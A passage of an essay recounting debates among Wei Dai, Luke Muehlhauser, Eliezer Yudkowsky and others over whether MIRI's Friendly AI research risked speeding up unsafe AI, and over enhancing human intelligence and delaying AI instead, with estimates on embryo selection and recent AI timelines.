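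They also disagreed about *d*. Nesov thought that if a few people stopped discussing decision theory, it would barely reduce the number of people advancing UFAI, and that the existing ideas were too weak to be dangerous. Dai replied that these people made up a large share of those trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their choices might matter more than Nesov supposed.

The example leaves out a benefit Nesov had in mind, that theory developed now might help the enhanced humans later. Direct work with no chance of success by itself would still break even in the example if it raised *w* by a quarter, say from 30% to 37.5%. This may be the best argument for early research, but it favours the single-use topics that Dai recommended. Progress in metaethics could increase *w* while adding little to *d*.

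### Keeping the team sane

People at the institute also replied to Dai that it was too early to decide. Even if an attempt at FAI looks too dangerous now, further study may change that estimate, so a team should investigate before anyone gives up. Dai took up this reply in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* in May 2012. It made sense to him, except that the investigation is itself risky if the investigators are not fully rational. They may overestimate their own abilities. After years of developing theory, they may be unwilling to write it off, or may have grown attached to their status as FAI researchers. If the team does decide to stop, members who disagree may leave and start their own general AI projects, taking the dangerous knowledge with them.

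Commenters mostly looked for safeguards in the organisation rather than in individuals. One suggested separating the people who judge feasibility from those who would build the AI. Another cited a NASA software team whose testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with its engineers. A third proposed two groups, one trying to prove that a design was feasible and the other trying to prove that it wasn't. Dai liked how open cryptography chooses standard algorithms, with dozens of teams submitting designs and attacking one another's, but he doubted that a Friendly AI organisation would have the people and money to do the same.

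One commenter explained how independent checks can be used to estimate the number of errors that everybody has missed. Publishers give the same text to two proofreaders and compare their lists. If both find the same 16 errors, and one finds 4 more and the other 8 more, the usual estimate is that 4 × 8 / 16 = 2 errors remain. The calculation assumes that the proofreaders miss errors independently. Another commenter cited Hatton (1997) on software, where separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. Two Friendly AI teams with the same philosophical training would have a similar problem, since both could overlook the same false assumption and be reassured by their agreement.

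Muehlhauser replied in 2013 that he had nothing special to say about sanity and hoped the matter would become clearer. He wrote that MIRI was still years away from recruiting an FAI team, and that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should eventually try to build an FAI itself. He asked whether the question affected what MIRI should do now.

Dai thought that trying to build Friendly AI did raise the danger. He argued that every reasonable safeguard people had suggested would double the resources needed or multiply them several times, and put careful builders further behind careless ones. That made success less likely and the harm from present work harder to justify. He worried less about an attempt by Yudkowsky than about the work drawing in more and more people. MIRI was holding workshops on the mathematics of Friendly AI, and he expected some of the people it attracted to become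 interested in the technical problems for their own sake. If MIRI later concluded that the work was dangerous, Dai asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?" Muehlhauser acknowledged the point and said that Yudkowsky had suggested the three of them discuss it in person.

He had a more substantial reply to the charge of doing harm. He had always assumed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, and he thought a nonprofit was unlikely to build one before the wider world built general AI, or even to speed up general AI noticeably. If so, both *f* and *d* in the example above are small. He suggested that MIRI's work could still be useful, since an AI with 120 "points" of safety effort is surely better than one with 40.

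Dai denied this, arguing that an AI that is almost Friendly could be worse than one that is indifferent to people. A small error in a good set of goals may produce a world full of suffering, while an indifferent AI merely replaces people with something worthless. Muehlhauser had found this argument persuasive in an earlier discussion and agreed that it deserved more analysis. It also seriously complicates the worked example, which counts all failures as equally bad. But nobody in the exchange showed how likely such a near miss is.

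### Why MIRI did the technical work

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and later a co-founder of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) summarized twelve disagreements from the conversation, none of them about whether research on Friendly AI could speed up UFAI. The critics mostly doubted that the research would be useful.

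In the full transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky's reason for trying to build Friendly AI was that civilisation was not handling the problem and he did not expect that to change, so MIRI should "just go do it". He had little hope that MIRI could make a reckless project's AI safe by bringing it a set of results thirty years later. He thought only a project that had taken safety seriously from the start could use them, though he no longer insisted that this project be at MIRI.

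Muehlhauser had turned from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013 for a wider set of reasons. Nobody else would start the technical work. It also attracted more brilliant people than strategy did, and he hoped to interest them in strategy later. Academics took it more seriously, and other groups had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy and community building. He also expected that people would learn some strategic facts only by trying to design an FAI. His main example was how AIs worse than an indifferent one are distributed around the Friendly designs, which was the danger Dai had pressed on him. Muehlhauser treated Dai's worry as a reason to do the research, while Dai thought the information was not worth getting that way. When Dai asked what MIRI had learned about strategy from the work so far, Muehlhauser said "very little", since it had only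 just begun.

Karnofsky preferred to leave many of the hardest problems until more advanced AI tools could help with them. Yudkowsky answered that there might be no time left by then, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe. Steinhardt questioned the need to build safety in from the start, arguing that the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add it to a system.

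That last disagreement bears on Dai's worry about dual use. Yudkowsky expected only about 10% of the work on an FAI to go into choosing its goals, or the rule by which it learns them. The other 90% would go into getting the rest of the AI right, so that those goals survived its self-improvement. If he was right, Friendly AI researchers must study much of what makes an AI capable, and most of their results could interest a careless builder. If Steinhardt was right, they could leave more of that work to others and would have fewer such results to leak.

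## Enhancing human minds first and delaying AI

Dai suggested producing many more geniuses and letting them attempt Friendly AI, as an alternative to building it directly. By "geniuses" he meant people at about John von Neumann's level, with an IQ of 180 or more, and he wrote that cloning and embryo selection were known ways to increase their number. Other routes would raise the intelligence of living people through drugs or brain surgery, or upload minds and then improve them as software.

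These routes would take very different amounts of time. A clone or a selected embryo would have to grow up and learn mathematics. An adult who took an effective drug could start work at once, but nobody had such a drug. One commenter, who expected new drugs to improve alertness or stamina more than ability, said people had been waiting for a pharmaceutical revolution since the 1960s. An upload might think much faster than a person, but only after somebody had learned to scan and run a human brain.

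Dai therefore paired enhancement with an attempt to delay "all significant AI efforts" until the new researchers were adults, but he did not say how to achieve the delay. The delay was the more demanding half of the strategy, because Yudkowsky had ruled out a general halt in 2008 on the grounds that it would need almost everyone's cooperation.

Dai also thought that failure would be less severe with enhancement. If it ended in disaster, the future was more likely to be "at least partly influenced by human values", presumably because the minds in control would have started out human. But enhanced people could still build a UFAI that left nothing human, and Yudkowsky had warned that enhancement might drive some of them mad. Dai himself later argued that an almost Friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one. By the same reasoning, a deranged upload with only half of human morality might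 be a worse ruler than a machine with none, which weakens his argument for enhancement.

### Modest superintelligences

In March 2012 Dai made the proposal more concrete in his post "Modest Superintelligences". He wanted to show that people could influence the Singularity for the better even if an intelligence explosion was impossible. A modest superintelligence (MSI) is a group of minds that people could create without relying on fast self-improvement or other doubtful assumptions about intelligence, and that could take control of the future and prevent existential risks.

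He numbered the levels, starting with von Neumann as MSI-0. MSI-1 is about ten thousand people of von Neumann's ability, educated and indoctrinated from birth to work together towards a goal. MSI-2 replaces them with a much larger population of brain emulations running faster than human speed, and MSI-3 has vastly more copies, running faster still. Each level could work on creating the next.

Dai estimated that MSI-1 would cost $100 billion, at $10 million a clone, and compared this to the Apollo programme. He thought that any country that paid for it would have a reasonable chance of gaining an insurmountable technological lead, and that a Singularitarian organisation could at least lobby a government to do so. Money is probably not the obstacle, since Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model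 over safety concerns*).

Biology is a bigger obstacle to cloning von Neumann. One commenter pointed out that nobody could clone humans, and that the method used for Dolly the sheep would cause huge numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success. Another argued that his clones would regress to the mean. If von Neumann was one in a billion and intelligence is 50% genetic, they would on average be only about one in 500, because much of what made him exceptional was not in his genes.

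The size of the programme partly makes up for this. On the usual IQ scale, with a standard deviation of 15, a one-in-a-billion score is about 190. At 50% heritability, the clones would average 145, with a standard deviation of about 10.6, and about five of ten thousand clones would reach 180. At 80% heritability, near the top of the range from twin studies of adults, the average would be 172 and nearly 1,200 would reach 180. How many people at that level the $100 billion would produce therefore depends heavily on the heritability of IQ, which geneticists still dispute.

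Other commenters doubted that the indoctrination was feasible. One found it more fantastical than the enhancement, and asked why large numbers of educated people do not already amount to a superintelligence. If the reason is that they fail to coordinate, Dai had assumed that the hard part was already solved.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

A commenter in the 2011 thread asked why smarter humans would not build a UFAI under the same economic and political pressures as everyone else. Dai replied that they would be more careful, partly because the gap in difficulty between an FAI and a UFAI would look smaller to them. Another commenter objected that getting such people to reduce AI risk is itself an alignment problem, since they might ignore the risk or speed up AI development. Dai's writing comes closest to answering this with the indoctrination in MSI-1, which assumes the problem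 is already solved.

The strongest reply to Dai came fourteen years later, in the discussion of Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). A commenter, who described the comment as a quarter devil's advocacy, observed that existing geniuses mostly do not work on Friendly AI and have probably done more to advance unfriendly AI. On the simplest model, more geniuses would therefore speed everything up, and humanity would reach the same bad end sooner. The commenter also rejected the idea of an inverted U, in which the danger rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls once they are clever enough, because raw intelligence and good judgement about AI seemed more or less independent. The commenter added that a few thousand super-geniuses would not end up in charge, since millions of people are already cleverer than the politicians and executives who make the decisions.

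Selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence might help, but the commenter thought the science did not exist yet. The commenter later added that even if it did, there was no reason to expect parents to choose truth-seeking children over ambitious ones. This seriously weakens Dai's case, because his strategy depends on the new minds being better at caution than at engineering, and today's smartest people have shown little sign of that.

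In 2013, Muehlhauser was not convinced that enhancement would do much to make people notice the risk and act sensibly. He doubted that rationality keeps rising with IQ. He also did not think the outcome would change much if AI development came to depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware.

He gave most weight to economic growth. A powerful enhancement technology would spread widely and speed up science in general, including AI. With regret, he leaned towards the view that a slower-growing world had a better chance of Friendly AI. Much of his thinking had not yet adjusted to this view, and he had recently read some economic news with glee before remembering that it was bad according to his own model.

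If growth was the problem, the obvious remedy was to reserve the technology for Friendly AI researchers. Muehlhauser thought it would be "awfully hard" to do this through secrecy. It might happen by accident if the technique had a serious side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that deterred most AI researchers but not the most devoted altruists. One reader suggested that MIRI could instead pay for its employees to use genetic selection and hope that their children grew up caring about Friendly AI.

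A participant in the 2011 thread made a less demanding proposal, which did not require anyone to settle the order of events. The participant suggested that some organisation, perhaps the Singularity Institute, should plan how to use uploads or enhanced researchers if they appeared. It could try to be the first to run a sped-up team of uploaded researchers, or write better textbooks for whoever came later. The participant did not think this was a top priority yet, but expected it to clearly become one in another 20 years, around 2031, when it might be too late for some of the preparations.

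### Embryo selection and the time it takes

Embryo selection is the only one of Dai's genetic routes that companies now sell. Parents have several embryos made by IVF, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a statistical model adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = *E*(*n*) × *σ*

where *E*(*n*) is the expected value of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among siblings. *E*(*n*) grows slowly. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. For IQ, *σ* is roughly 15 × √(*R*²/2), where *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the model predicts. The 2 is there because only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between siblings.

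Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the models of the time would give a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect, which has since launched publicly as Herasight, was telling prospective customers that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six points on average. If the gain is six points, *σ* is 6 / 1.54, or 3.9 points, and the company's model would have to predict about 14% of the variation in IQ. The company's figure is a sales claim, and nobody can check it against grown children for many years.

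Even if the claim is right, it falls far short of what Dai wanted. A six-point rise in the average makes an IQ of 180 about eight times as common, if the normal curve holds that far out. But 180 is so rare that fewer than one in a million children of average parents, selected in this way, would be expected to reach it. Children of very gifted parents would be more likely to. Selecting from a hundred embryos instead of ten would raise the gain only to about 9.8 points.

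The larger estimated IQ gains in this literature come from repeating the selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from those, and choose again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that five rounds might raise IQ by as much as 65 points. In 2011 a commenter on Dai's outline cited an expert estimate that usable eggs and sperm from stem cells were less than a decade away, which proved wrong. In September 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University made eggs from human skin cells by a different method, but the few embryos that developed had abnormal chromosomes.

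Uploading is further off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and making a working copy of one would take more than a wiring diagram.

Childhood adds a further delay. An embryo that parents choose in January 2027 will be born that autumn and turn 25, a reasonable age for a new researcher, in 2052.

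AI forecasts now use a very different timescale. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written on 10 November for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would choose AI alone over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

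Their biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Simple extrapolations of other trends pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. An error of several years would matter a great deal to an AI company, but it would still leave too little time for an embryo to grow into an adult.

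The plan therefore depends on delaying AI. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. Ortutay reported that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled this as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

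Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland got similar results, but this is weak confirmation because both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model.

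Getting from the end of 2027 to 2052 would take more than seventy delays of 126 days. The AI Futures Project's preferred plan, an international deal, would spread development over "maybe a decade or so", as one of the forecasters told Axios in *First look* (2026). Even that is less than half the time a selected embryo needs. AI might speed up the biology, as one commenter in the 2011 thread hoped when imagining a harmless mathematical AI that designed the machinery for uploading. That would help the routes that work on adults or scanned brains, but it cannot do much to shorten childhood. Dai's original programme is therefore feasible only if AI is halted for decades, and he said less about delaying AI than about enhancing minds.

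### What MIRI and Dai now say

MIRI has come to support both parts of the 2011 proposal. Its 2024 strategy update made halting AI progress a priority and ranked policy and communication above research. According to the update, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to pursue cognitive enhancement, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter minds that resulted. In 2025 the two argued for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

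This is close to what Dai had recommended to the institute, and nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's position in 2008. Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind because alignment turned out to be much harder than MIRI had hoped, not because of a breakthrough in enhancement.

The change of course did not satisfy Dai. In his 2025 post he argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI, was bad however hard alignment proved to be, and that the arguments available at the time already showed this. He had been making the case since 2004, when he suggested that the institute publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and study human cognition to prepare for intelligence amplification. He argued that a small team working fast and in secret could not get the outside scrutiny its philosophy needed, and he knew of no legitimate process by which it could decide how to govern the result.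 He thought it lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen well short of working, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

One commenter agreed that nobody should build such an AI but defended the attempt, arguing that one can try to solve the problem, use the answer if it survives every check, and otherwise build nothing. Dai replied that he might have excused the plan if MIRI had said at the time that nobody should build one, but he could not recall it doing so. He also distrusted the argument that if somebody is going to do it anyway, it had better be us, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. His criticism seems fair, since the plan's safety depended on MIRI knowing when to stop.

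The commenter who had argued against more geniuses thought that MIRI's attempt to build an FAI probably did little to speed up the race, since the AI company DeepMind pursued a very different line of research and probably never expected MIRI to succeed. The commenter thought MIRI's loud talk about superintelligence may have done more. Dai's post cites an account in which Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. If the commenter is right, part of the harm Dai feared came from publicity, which a campaign for enhancement and delay would also have needed.

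By 2026 Dai had become less hopeful about enhancement. When a questioner described his first choice as an AI pause plus human intelligence enhancement, he did not object, and went on to discuss what to do without a pause. But in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) listed human flaws that he thought would be hard to fix even with enhancement or help from AI. He wrote that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and do not realise how bad they are, citing early MIRI as an example. They are also easy to manipulate and strongly motivated by status. He argued that because of such flaws, humans cannot safely build or oversee powerful AI, or serve as the standard for its goals.

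This brings Dai closer to Muehlhauser's 2013 view that intelligence may not be the missing ingredient, while Yudkowsky and Soares have moved closer to Dai's 2011 view that it is. They agree that AI development should stop for a long time. Many people who share their worries think it won't stop for long enough to help, and one participant in a recent discussion had held that opinion since the early 1990s.

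Yudkowsky and Soares differ most from Dai on what would justify ending a halt. In their plan, enhanced people would use the time to solve alignment. Dai sets no date and wants the halt to continue until humanity has corrected itself enough to be trusted with reshaping the universe. His main reason for hope is that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on such problems over a very long period.
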